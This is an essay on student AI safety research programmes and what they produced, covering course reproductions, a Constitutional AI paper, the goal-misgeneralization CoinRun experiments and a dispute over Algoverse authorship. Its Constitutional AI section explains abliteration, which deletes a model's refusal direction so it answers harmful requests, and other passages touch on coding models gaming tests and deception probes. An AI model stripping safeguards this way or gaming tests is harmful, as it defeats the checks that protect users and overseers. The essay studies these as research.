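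The grader should also check the text against the tables, because a sincere effort can still reach the wrong conclusion. The greedy-agent claim is one example. The fishing report has a smaller one. According to its text, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the extra sentence in its prompt, but in the table it lasted 7.7 months with the sentence and one month without it. A supervisor who reads drafts could catch both errors in an afternoon.

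### Where such reports can go

NeurIPS promises to value failures to reproduce as highly as confirmations, provided the authors document what they tried. Authors who want a workshop can submit to the BlackboxNLP 2026 challenge, which asks them to test published findings against trivial baselines, such as a random-order negotiator, and on new datasets. The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops, which began at NeurIPS in 2020, ask for sensible ideas that failed and an explanation of why, so a group whose own new method did not work would fit there better than in a reproducibility track.

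Reproductions are useful because other people rely on published results. The summer-school slides give an example from medicine. During the pandemic, several papers proposed detecting COVID from chest X-rays, and a later study found that a classifier could identify cases from the background of the images. Training a new, more accurate classifier on the same images would not have revealed this. Reviewers elsewhere may still object that a reproduction contains little that is new. The organisers of the challenge concede that machine learning's usual standard of novelty does not reward such work, which is partly why they moved the challenge to a better-known journal.

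The reply is weaker for a paper that nobody uses, and a course with dozens of groups will get through the important papers quickly. Agents can also now do much of the routine rerunning. Under Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the instructions for the 2026 event, each agent picks out a paper's claims, tests them and logs the work on a fixed template. Automated judges found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Students can add more by testing whether a claim holds in a different setting, as the Amsterdam group did with the rubbish version, or by resolving disagreements between the agents about a paper.

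### Bachelor students in Siegen

The University of Siegen in Germany tried a similar assignment with less experienced students. In a 2025 practical course, bachelor students worked alone or in teams of two or three over a semester and posted their reproductions on arXiv or OSF, a public research archive. Joeran Beel's summary of the course covers six preprints by eleven students. Beel sees public release as part of the training, because strangers can inspect the code. Most of the projects were about recommender systems, so students who want peer review could submit to a conference in that field, such as RecSys. Mauro (2026), in *[RecSys 2026] First Call for Reproducibility Papers*, invited work of this kind.

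Artur Papoyan's report is the most critical of the six. He ran eight full cycles of The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that writes research papers on its own. Coding errors ruined 38% of the experiments, the system mistook well-known ideas for new ones, and some manuscripts contained placeholder images. Each paper cost about $9 and took three hours.

The other five reports largely confirmed the original work. Nick Petker, for instance, found that a method for stopping a standard accuracy test early cut computing by about 40%, as long as the settings were not too aggressive. Two teams separately found that the ranking of recommender algorithms changes over time.

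Those two teams were testing a method that Beel had helped to publish, so the students could take their questions to someone who knew the original work. But it is awkward to tell an instructor that his result does not hold, and a course that wants honest negative results would do better to have someone else grade those projects.

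## Shorter formats: a seven-week course in Japan and a course hackathon in France

The bachelor students in Siegen had a semester for one reproduction. Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo teaches its AI safety course in seven weeks, and the Turing Seminar, a course at two French universities, ended in 2023 with weekend projects. Most students in these courses planned experiments or summarized other people's experiments. One Shibaura student published a workshop paper but seems to have done much of the work after the class.

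### Seven Wednesday mornings

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes Phan Xuan Tan's 2024 course, which met for three and a half hours a week. The 35 students were mostly graduates in science and engineering, with some exchange students, and worked in seven fixed groups. The first two weeks covered the basics of machine learning. By week four, each group had to present a known model failure, such as making up facts, and sketch a way to test for it. Weeks five and six covered alignment, and the groups gave their final presentations in week seven.

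The course had no programming labs because the students came from mixed backgrounds, and Tan and colleagues cared more that they learned to recognize a failure and plan a test for it than to program. The final report was therefore a research plan of more than two pages. Each group chose a different topic and wrote down what could go wrong, whom it would harm, how to test for it, what would count as success and why the proposed remedy made sense. The report and final presentation earned half the grade, the midterm presentation 30% and attendance 20%. Tan graded the project on the clarity of the risk analysis, the choice of evaluation methods, the evidence and argument, and how well the group communicated.

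The official 2024 syllabus, Tan's *Artificial Intelligence*, has a different marking scheme, with half the marks for presentation, half for discussion, and no mention of a report. It also sets 190 minutes of homework a week, or about 22 hours over the course. Including classes, each student had about 47 hours for everything from gradient descent to the final presentation.

This is roughly Princeton's proposal assignment without the experiments that follow. It lets students practise scoping with little work, and supervising seven plans takes far less time than helping seven groups debug their code. But a group never finds out whether its plan would have worked, for example whether the effect exists or whether its automated grader gives the same score each time.

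At the end, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous survey, and 16 of them (84.2%) were satisfied with the course. Across all 35 students, the figure could be as low as 46% if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, or as high as 91% if they were all satisfied. Around four-fifths of respondents thought they had at least somewhat achieved each of three learning goals, while two of the 19 said they had not achieved them at all. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show what the course caused, because they didn't test students before and after it and nobody graded the reports blind.

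Some students asked for coding, and others wanted fewer guest lectures. Tan and colleagues plan to have the instructor run five- to eight-minute demonstrations instead of labs. Tan's 2025 syllabus keeps the format but mentions a "paper-like report". Coding agents have since weakened the case for leaving out experiments.

### The paper that followed

Tan and colleagues report that one group's project grew into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, but they don't name the paper. It is very probably *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* by Menke and Tan (2025), the only paper by Tan listed in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers. Antonio-Gabriel Chacón Menke was an exchange student from Kempten in Germany, and Menke's home page lists the course among the classes taken at Shibaura.

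In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes its own answers against a set of written principles and rewrites them, and its developers then train it on the improved answers. Menke and Tan tested only the first part. They gave four small open models a harmful request, asked each model to criticize its reply, and then asked it to rewrite the reply using the criticism.

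Ordinary chat models would have refused most of the requests at the start, leaving nothing to correct. Menke and Tan therefore used abliteration, which deletes the direction in a model's activations that goes with refusing. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation of a token, then

new h = h − (h · r) × r

where h · r measures how far h points along r. Take a model with two numbers per token, with h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · r is 3 + 4 = 7, and the new activation is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which no longer points along r at all. The Harvard students who planted "dust" in Llama added a direction, and abliteration takes one out.

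The test used 90 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with 15 in each of six categories of harm. Self-criticism worked best on the two Llama models, Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Llama. DeepSeek made R1-Llama, a reasoning model, by training a Llama model on the output of its larger R1. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify their replies as harmful, and some of their criticisms suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 tended to identify the problem and add a warning, but leave the harmful content in.

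R1-Llama produced no harmful rewrites in several categories. But with 15 requests per category, a model that gave harmful answers 18% of the time would have a 5% chance of giving none, so these results show little more than that the rate is low.

Menke and Tan also argue that R1-Llama was more stable than Llama 3.1 because its results had a lower standard deviation (31.60% against 49.02%). But when every result is a yes or a no, the standard deviation depends only on the rate and the number of trials. The two figures match, to the second decimal, what 90 answers per model would give if 10 of R1-Llama's and 35 of Llama 3.1's were harmful. They therefore reflect only R1-Llama's lower rate of harmful answers, not greater stability. The gap between 10 and 35 is still much too large to be chance.

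The cause is less certain. Menke and Tan credit R1-Llama's reasoning step, but DeepSeek built R1-Llama from the Llama 3.1 base model, while Meta had instruction-trained the other model, so the two differ in much more than whether they reason. Running R1-Llama with the reasoning switched off would have been a fairer comparison.

The rewriting step has a simpler problem. Its prompt tells the model to refuse politely if the question is harmful, so a model could follow that instruction, ignore the criticism, and still appear to have corrected itself. Running the same prompt without the criticism would control for this, and would take 360 more replies across the four models.

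### What came after the course

DeepSeek released R1-Llama on 20 January 2025, and the workshop's submission deadline was 10 February. The experiments on R1-Llama, the model in the paper's title, therefore took place within three weeks, almost certainly after the group had handed in its report. The course had no labs, so any code probably also came from outside it. The class probably introduced the group to Tan and gave it its subject, since Constitutional AI was a discussion topic in week five.

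An April 2025 version of the paper includes benchmark tests that Menke and Tan added to see what else abliteration had damaged. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on four of the fourteen tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | R1-Llama | Gemma-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| Truthfulness (a short TruthfulQA) | −1.2 | −0.5 | −6.0 | −9.6 |
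| Everyday moral judgements | −0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −20.0 |
| Recognizing illegal activities | −2.2 | −0.4 | −7.3 | −7.7 |

Abliteration damaged the models that were bad at self-criticism much more than the others, so the paper's comparison between kinds of model partly reflects that damage. The clearest case is Qwen's drop on moral judgements. After abliteration, it almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, although it could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test.

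This explanation fits Qwen better than Gemma. Even after abliteration, Gemma scored 71.8% on moral judgements, above Llama 3.1 (59.4%) and R1-Llama (56.2%), but it was worse than both at criticizing itself. Gemma also has no built-in way to take a system prompt, so it was the only model that did the task without the instruction to act as an ethical evaluator. Menke and Tan tried putting the instruction in the user's message instead, but got more harmful answers.

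The extra tests led to a more cautious claim about the other models. The abstract in the workshop's record says they "struggled with" detecting harm, while the April version says only that they improved less.

The conclusion that the approach can make small models safer needs a similar limit. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) also carried out the training stage, using Llama 3-8B. Training cut the success rate of attacks by 40.8%, but the model became less helpful and showed clear signs of collapse, in which a model deteriorates from training on machine-written text. A small model may be able to correct an answer when prompted but unable to learn from its corrections.

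The paper has two authors, Menke and the instructor. Groups at Shibaura had about five members, so several students who presumably worked on the class project are not listed as authors, perhaps because they did not want to continue. Menke's home page lists a separate research stay at Shibaura, on Constitutional AI among other subjects, and a later master's thesis on steering vectors for AI safety. The course contributed to the paper, but Menke's decision to stay on and do research with the instructor probably contributed at least as much.

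The ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution, held in Singapore on 27 April, was about how people and AI systems change each other over time. Menke and Tan did not study any people, but the call for papers was open to submissions from all areas of machine learning.

### A weekend in Paris

The Turing Seminar is an AI safety course at ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm, two selective French schools that train many of the country's researchers. EffiSciences, a French group that promotes AI safety, ended the 2023 course with a hackathon on 11 and 12 November, where 44 participants produced 28 projects.

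The organisers' public list covers 27 of the weekend's projects, by 43 students, about a third of whom worked alone. Going by the summaries, three projects analysed data or ran a model. About twenty were literature reviews, summaries or critiques, on subjects such as the EU's AI Act, DeepMind's alignment plan and the risk of locked-in values in China. The others included a short story about a deceptive AI and an estimate of how likely it is that an AI catastrophe would happen without a model faking its good intentions, which the author put at 71%.

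The strongest experiment was David Heurtel-Depeiges's. Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Dictionary learning breaks a network's activations into a larger set of features in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Anthropic had published a well-known paper applying this method to language models a month earlier, and Heurtel-Depeiges tried it on a network that processes images. Of 100 random features, 46 had a single clear meaning, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons.

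Judgements like these depend on the person looking at the images. One feature was labelled as pointy metallic objects, but a reader thought it represented such objects packed together in rows. The reader suggested giving the label to another model, asking it to pick matching images from a random sample, and checking whether the feature responded to the same ones. This test would have been a good project for a second weekend.

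Another student, Akedjou Achraff Adjileye, showed that the logit lens also works on vision models. The logit lens is a way to read off what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. Both students applied an existing method to a new kind of network, a project small enough for two days.

A weekend gives each person perhaps 16 hours, which is about what one Harvard student reported spending on all the course's projects and experiments. Yet all of Harvard's groups had to run an experiment, while nearly all of the French students wrote instead. The assignment explains part of this difference. Spreading out the work probably also matters, because someone with 16 hours over four weeks can leave a model training overnight or notice a mistake between work sessions. In 2023, students also had no coding agents to do the work for them.

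The organisers seem to have published no scores or grading criteria, only brief comments such as "very good execution" or that a piece needed polishing. They thought some projects could become valuable blog posts, which is a sensible target for a good literature review. There is no sign that any of the 28 projects became a workshop paper, although nobody seems to have published a follow-up. One pair wrote a critique of an organiser's sceptical essay about interpretability. The organiser argued back in the margins but still included the critique in the list.

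### One paper from seven groups

One accepted paper from seven groups is a rate of 14%. The numbers are too small to compare this with Harvard, where at least three of nineteen projects continued. The 95% confidence interval for one success in seven runs from 0.4% to 58%.

Courses that produce a paper are also more likely to publicize their results. If twenty courses each have seven groups, and each group has a 2% chance of getting a paper into a workshop, then the chance that a given course gets at least one paper in is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Two or three of the twenty courses would then have a paper to report, and each of those would appear to have a success rate of at least 14%, when the true rate is 2%.

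Tan taught the course and co-wrote both the workshop paper and the evaluation of the course. Tan and colleagues call the workshop paper anecdotal evidence, but they also say it shows that a course without coding can lead to real research when students choose to go further. That condition makes the course's effect hard to judge, because Menke might well have written a paper during the research stay without taking the class.

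The published record doesn't show how many groups submitted papers, because workshops publish only what they accept. If Menke's group was the only one to submit, every submission was accepted, and the other six groups may not have been interested in publishing. If four groups submitted and three were rejected, Tan's students were keen to publish but most of their reports weren't ready.

A paper's acceptance is also a poor measure of a course meant to teach 35 people to recognize and test for failures. To measure that learning, Tan could ask students to criticize the same flawed evaluation in a short exercise in weeks one and seven, and have a colleague mark the answers without knowing which week they came from. To measure research output, Tan could email the seven groups a year later and ask what they had submitted and whether it was accepted.

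## AI Safety Camp: part-time projects and the goal misgeneralization paper

Menke stayed at Shibaura to do research after the course had ended. AI Safety Camp, an online programme that started in 2018, lets people try alignment research without taking a course. Volunteers work part-time in small teams for three or four months, without credit or grades. In 2021, one of these teams began a paper that ICML accepted for its main track a year later, and the experiment in it became one of the best known in alignment. People will probably cite it as evidence that beginners can do important work in a few months, so it is useful to know how the team did it and how many others have managed something similar.

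### Three months with a project lead

AI Safety Camp has changed its format several times. In 2021, participants met first and then agreed on a research proposal, and six teams formed. According to *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, the next edition offered open problems that established researchers had proposed and would supervise. Since 2023, each project has had a lead who proposes the question, turns it into a plan with some help from the organisers, reads the applications and picks the team. The 2026 edition also had named project leads.

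Junior researchers can lead projects. In *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, the organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, accept as a lead anyone who is a year into a PhD or has finished a research programme such as the camp itself. They help at the start, and then the lead runs the project. Each lead works with the team on one project, whereas one teaching fellow at Harvard met most of the groups in the class.

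AI Safety Camp applicants choose a project before they join, so everyone on a team wants to work on its question. Harvard selected students for the class as a whole, so its groups still had to find a question.

In 2023, AI Safety Camp asked team members to work at least ten hours a week. One later edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per team. Five people working ten hours a week for thirteen weeks put in 650 hours, about as much as four Amsterdam students working full-time for a month, and more than fourteen times what a Harvard team probably spent.

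The camp relies on donors, while some other research programmes charge their participants. In 2023 it could not promise stipends because a grant had fallen through. The organisers later warned that the camp would probably close without more money, but it has run at least twice since.

### The coin at the end of the level

The 2021 team wanted to demonstrate a failure that alignment researchers had only described. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns to do whatever earned them. Even if the reward is exactly right, the agent may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent keeping its skills in a new situation but using them to pursue the wrong goal. Earlier research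 had mostly looked at agents that stopped doing anything sensible in new situations.

The paper's main example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and other hazards, and is rewarded only for touching a coin, which in the standard game is always at the far right. The team trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the hazards well, but unless it happened to bump into the coin, it ran past it to the end of the level.

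During training, the agent earned the same reward for reaching the end as for reaching the coin, so it could not learn from the rewards which one mattered. Running right is also simpler to learn than going to the coin.

The team ran three more tests in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
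| Maze with gems | A yellow gem | A yellow star and a red gem | Nearly always went to the yellow star |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them |

In the gem maze, the training rewards were consistent with following either colour or shape, so neither choice is wrong. The maze shows which one this kind of network favours.

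The team also checked whether its own training had caused the behavior by testing a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. In the modified levels, that agent also ran past the coin.

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it to the end about a third as often, but it also died or got stuck more often. One early reader suggested that the agent had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at anything more complicated.

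*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reproduced the original failure and found a similar remedy. An agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level during testing. This is a good model for a class that wants to do a replication with a small change, because the original result directly raises the question of how much variety is enough.

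In *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, an agent with the standard training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers think the 3.63-point difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the trained agent didn't go after the coin. Without the baseline, a reader could have concluded from the 59% that the agent had learned to seek out the coin.

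The goal misgeneralization result is now historical, and it concerns small networks playing games. The team said the experiments show that the failure can happen, but don't prove that it will happen in systems people care about.

The same ambiguity matters for the language models of 2025 and 2026. The emergent misalignment that Harvard's applicants had to reproduce is one example, since insecure code could come from a model that only writes bad code or from one that is malicious in general. A coding model rewarded for passing automated tests is closer to the coin example. If every solution that passes during training is also correct, the reward can't distinguish a model that aims for correct code from one that aims to pass. Developers can look for tasks where correct code and passing code differ, much as the team moved the coin.

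### From the camp to the conference

The team took its question from earlier proposals. Matthew Barnett had described the keys-and-chests game on a forum in 2019, and Evan Hubinger had suggested the idea behind the cheese maze. The games came from Procgen, a public benchmark, and the team adapted its training code from a public repository. When the results appeared, Shah, who had advised the team and so wasn't a neutral reader, wrote that he was glad someone had finally run these experiments. A course could collect questions by asking researchers which experiments they have described but never run.

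Each training run took about 30 hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. If a rented V100 cost $3 an hour, a run would have cost about $90, and Harvard's $500 per group would have paid for five runs. A team with a month could have shown the basic effect, but would have struggled to test several games and rates of random coins.

| Stage | Date | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Camp team | Early 2021 | Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator |
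| First preprint | May 2021 | The same four and Lee Sharkey |
| Workshop at ICML 2021 | July 2021 | Langosco and Sharkey |
| Main track of ICML 2022 | July 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and David Krueger |

The workshop version is *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. ICML's page for it lists only two people, perhaps because they submitted or presented it. Sharkey had been on another team at the same camp that was trying to interpret agents that played CoinRun. Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, joined after the first preprint. Le is missing from the final author list, and there is no public explanation of why, or of how the others divided the work.

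The camp had listed the conference paper's first author as an outside collaborator, but the authors credit the organisers with bringing them together. A course that puts students in fixed groups would have had trouble forming this team.

The workshop accepted the paper within about half a year of the camp's start, and the main-track paper took another year. During that year, the team renamed the failure from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization" and wrote a formal definition. In 2021 the team had treated a formal definition as out of scope and relied on an informal idea of what a goal is.

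The definition needs a way to tell a policy that pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped pursuing anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team borrowed a method from Laurent Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of the same path:

P(path | agent) = average, over all possible goals, of P(path | heading for that goal)

P(path | device) = average, over all possible rule tables, of P(path | following that table)

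A device is a fixed table of rules that picks a move based on what is in the square ahead, such as a wall or empty space. Both explanations allow for some random moves. If a policy starts from many different places in a large room and always turns at the right moment to reach the same empty square, the agent explanation fits much better, because a table that sees only the next square can't do this reliably. If that square is where the cheese used to be, the policy has kept its skill but has the wrong goal. If the policy wanders at random, it has lost the skill.

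The team tried the method on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, which imitated the maze experiment.

The 2021 preprint acknowledges funding from the camp and from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, as well as guidance from Shah and Hubinger. It is less clear who funded and supervised the second year, but Krueger's arrival suggests that the team had an experienced researcher for at least part of it. The camp set no end date for the project.

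### What 27 teams produced in 2025

AI Safety Camp lists 27 projects from its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. Four were about stopping or pausing AI, through work such as a policy course and flyers on the streets of San Francisco, so counting papers would be a poor way to judge them.

Three of the project summaries mention a paper or a submission. One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers while Gemma does not rely on them at all, and submitted the work to AAAI, a large AI conference. Another team tested whether linear probes can detect deception in a language model, starting in early January and submitting to a workshop in mid-February. The probes did about as well as a second language model acting as judge, a result that agreed with a paper that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, produced at about the same time. The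 team then spent two more months on experiments, including a comparison of different kinds of probe. Students on a course project would not have had time for these experiments, because a course project normally ends with the write-up.

The third paper came from a much more closely supervised project. Abram Demski led it, gave a talk nearly every week, and met each of the four participants individually. They helped him revise a paper on his own research programme, and two of them became co-authors.

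Three is a minimum, because at least four other summaries read like the abstracts of papers, and one still contains commands from LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning researchers use. The remaining projects mostly describe software, datasets, surveys or early results. Nearly all the projects seem to have made something public, since the organisers' post has a heading for outputs under every project except a protest campaign that made videos, but an output can be as modest as a set of slides.

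Even the largest team, with 23 members, reported only preliminary findings from its study of how models predict numerical data. Another team compared brain signals with GPT-2's activations, found small correlations, and said it needed more experiments.

Two names from the Harvard projects also appear in this edition. Tim Hua, very probably the person whose test of chatbots and delusions the Harvard students reproduced, worked on interpretability. David Williams-King, very probably a co-author of the chain-of-thought paper, worked on an overview of methods for editing concepts inside models. If people move between programmes like this, several programmes can each claim some credit for the same researcher.

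### One famous paper

The organisers keep a list of results from the first nine editions, which has 84 entries, and invite people to add to it. Fifteen entries are papers, 11 are software and 58 are blog posts or similar items, some of them only planned. One paper appears twice and two are drafts, which leaves 12. Two of the 12 reached the main track of a large conference, two appeared in journals and three reached workshops. The other five were preprints or under review at the time, and conferences may have accepted some since.

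The other main-track paper was about reinforcement learning when the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. It took even longer. The team started at the first camp in early 2018, and NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021.

Two of the six teams in the fifth AI Safety Camp eventually published peer-reviewed papers. One was the goal misgeneralization paper, and the other, on balancing several objectives, appeared in a journal. A third team, which worked on making neural networks more modular, ran out of time before it could combine the parts of its project. Later camps were bigger, with 14 teams in one and 26 in another.

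The organisers' list has a similar problem, because people are more likely to add a result than to report that they gave up. In its notes, though, the organisers acknowledge that only about a quarter of the work on one post took place at the camp, and they think another participant would probably have written as much without it. The coin paper came from the older format, in which teams chose their own research questions, so it is weak evidence for the current system of project leads.

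Supporters can reply that a low success rate is fine if the successes are important enough. Suppose one project in 50 produces a paper worth 100 ordinary projects. The average value is then

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1 = 2.98

and two thirds of it comes from the rare successes. On these assumptions, a programme of 50 projects that lasted three months each would be a good investment even if 49 of them led nowhere much.

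Nobody could confirm the assumptions by looking at one programme. With 50 projects, the chance of no big success is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, in which case the average would be 1. One success would raise the average to about 3, and two to about 5, so three equally good programmes could report very different results. A course with nineteen projects a year, like Harvard's, would have no big success in 68% of years, and a department that judged it on those years might well close it.

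Counting new researchers gives more data than counting famous papers, and the organisers argue that most of the camp's value lies in training. They commissioned an assessment from Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, whose early estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. The assessment discloses that Yagudin is a former participant and that the camp paid for the work. The estimate depends on how many of those people would have entered the field anyway, which is hard to find out by asking people who liked the camp.

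## Algoverse: paid research mentoring and the question of authorship

Kevin Zhu founded Algoverse, a company that sells high school and university students team research projects much like AI Safety Camp's. In December 2025 the company became the subject of a public argument about whether one person can be an author of more than a hundred papers in a year. Class teams face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a teaching assistant, an instructor or a classmate who has left should be an author of their paper.

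### What the fee buys

Algoverse's AI Research Program lasts twelve weeks and meets online twice a week. High school students, undergraduates and people working in industry can apply from anywhere. Three or four students form a team with a mentor, who helps them choose a question, write the code, draft the paper and submit it to a conference. Each student pays $3,325, which covers computing, and the company offers scholarships to exceptional applicants who can't afford the fee.

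Students work five to ten hours a week, so a team of four works 240 to 480 hours in total. That is less than an Amsterdam group has in its month, but at least five times what a Harvard team of three probably spent on its final project. At full price the team pays $13,300, which is more than Harvard's largest possible computing bill for all of its final projects, although Harvard students also pay tuition.

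Algoverse's main selling point is publication. Its home page invites students to publish "professional research" at top AI conferences and reports that 15 of 22 teams had papers accepted in fall 2024 and 14 of 20 in winter. The company compares the combined rate of 69% with a typical 30–50% for established research institutions.

The comparison is loose because the company counts teams, and a team can send the same non-archival paper to several workshops. If each workshop accepted 40% of its submissions and decided independently, a team that submitted to three would get at least one acceptance 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The real chance would be lower, since a weak paper is likely to be rejected by all three. Still, a team success rate of 69% doesn't show that the papers were better than average.

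### Sixty papers, all at workshops

In October 2025, Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. Zhu credited deeper mentoring, tighter processes and higher standards. The list under the announcement has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers got into two workshops each. The company described the list as ongoing, so it may not have added the other six papers yet.

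All 63 entries are listed under the names or topics of 24 workshops, and none is a main-track paper. The announcement calls NeurIPS the field's most prestigious conference and uses the word "workshop" only in one heading, so a parent would probably not realize that the papers had passed a lighter review. Algoverse was plainer about 2024, when it congratulated six teams on their NeurIPS workshop papers. The seventh was probably in that year's NeurIPS track for high school projects.

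A few Algoverse papers have been accepted at venues more selective than workshops. One student paper appeared in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large language-processing conference. Algoverse also points to a main-conference paper at ICML, but one of the company's programme directors wrote it.

Zhu says that much of the paid programme's research concerns AI safety, and the paper titles support this. About twenty of the 54 papers are on subjects such as sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and emergent misalignment. Eight papers were at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, so Algoverse teams compete for places there with the class projects described in earlier sections.

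### A hundred papers in a year

The Guardian reported on 6 December 2025 that Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree at UC Berkeley, claimed 113 AI papers that year, 89 of them at NeurIPS that week. The October list has no main-track papers, so the 89 were probably all or nearly all workshop papers too. Landymore noted in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, Futurism's summary of the report, that many of the company's students were Zhu's co-authors.

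Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, started the argument on LinkedIn by writing that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers a year, let alone help write them. He told the Guardian that the papers were a "disaster" and that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to them. He was also fairly convinced that AI tools had done the work, but his published remarks include no evidence for this. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers. He said his teams used standard tools, including language models for copy-editing.

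Zhu told the Guardian that, at a minimum, he helped review the methodology and experimental design in proposals and read and commented on full drafts before submission.

That much is possible. If he spent one hour on each proposal and three on each draft, 113 papers would take 452 hours, or just under nine hours a week. If he also spent 20 hours checking the code and data behind each paper, that would add 2,260 hours, more than a full-time job. So Zhu and Farid can both be right, and they disagree mainly about how much an author has to do.

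Zhu replied to criticism again in 2026, in a comment on a forum post about AI safety programmes. He called the Guardian's narrative misleading, partly because his company's papers were a "rounding error" in submission growth. He said that reviewers had held his teams to the same standard as everyone else, and that he would be happy for workshops to raise it. NeurIPS received over 21,500 submissions in 2025, so the company's share is tiny. But workshop reviewers do the extra work, and at three reviews per paper, the 63 accepted papers alone took about 189 reviews. Submission quotas are meant to limit this load.

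According to the comment, Algoverse now runs an AI Safety Fellowship alongside its paid programme. Philanthropic organisations fund the fellowship, which began in the winter of 2025–26 and is free for participants.

### Who counts as an author

The best-known definition comes from medicine. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors treats authorship as both credit for a paper and responsibility for it. An author has to meet all four of its conditions:

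1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or critically revised its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy.

Anyone who meets only some of these belongs in the acknowledgements, according to *ICMJE Authorship Criteria*, a university journal's version of the rules.

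Machine learning conferences focus on the fourth condition. NeurIPS accepts only humans as authors and holds them fully responsible for the text, figures and methodology, whatever tools they used. Authors have to disclose AI tools only when the tools are part of the method, and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the policy (*NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure*, 2026). Teams largely decide for themselves how much a person must contribute to be an author.

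Zhu might meet the first two ICMJE conditions on many papers, going by his own description. Reviewing a proposal counts as design if the comments changed the experiment, and commenting on a full draft is close to critical revision. Outsiders can't tell which papers those were. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because he has to make sure that somebody checks the work when a question comes up, even if he doesn't do it himself. That would be a hard promise to keep on 113 papers whose other authors joined for a twelve-week programme.

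Universities recognize several ways an author list can be wrong. South Dakota State University's *Authorship Guidelines* distinguish gift authorship, which a team gives out of respect or because a known name might help the paper, from coerced authorship, which someone obtains by using their seniority. Ghost authorship means leaving out someone who made a substantial contribution.

Authorship customs differ most over money. The University of Toronto's *Authorship Guidelines* rule out authorship for anyone who only obtained the funding or provided technical services. But in many laboratories the last author runs the lab and, according to Marymount University, has often supplied the main idea along with mentoring, resources or funding. New York University's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, lists its heads last partly because they manage the centre. The same instructor could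 therefore be last author in one department and appear only in the acknowledgements in another.

### A class team of four

Suppose four students, Anna, Bilal, Carla and David, spend a term on the question from the Harvard project about delusions, which is whether regular reality checks make a chatbot less likely to agree with a deluded user. Elena, a teaching assistant, proposed the question. Frank, the instructor, paid for the conversations with $200 from the course budget. After the course, the students want to submit a workshop paper.

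| Person | Design or data | Writing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Wrote the code and ran the conversations | Wrote the methods section | Author |
| Bilal | Edited the fictional users and graded transcripts by hand | Revised the draft | Author |
| Carla | Analysed the results | Wrote the first draft | Author |
| David | Ran the pilot and designed the control | Wrote part of the class report, then left | Author if he revises and approves the paper |
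| Elena | Proposed the question | None so far | Depends on how much she designed |
| Frank | Paid for the runs | None | Acknowledgements |

The third and fourth conditions aren't in the table because they are the same for everyone. Each author has to read the final version, approve it and agree to answer for it.

Elena's case depends on what "proposed the question" means. If she wrote one line on a list of ideas, like the one Rinberg compiled at Harvard, and the students worked out the rest, they should thank her in the acknowledgements. If she also chose the comparison and told them to add neutral interruptions as a control, she contributed to the design and meets the first condition.

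In that case the team should give her a chance to meet the other conditions. ICMJE says teams should not use the writing conditions to keep out someone who did a real share of the research, so the students should send her the draft while there is still time to change it. She becomes an author if she revises it and takes responsibility for it. If she decides she is too busy, she goes in the acknowledgements instead.

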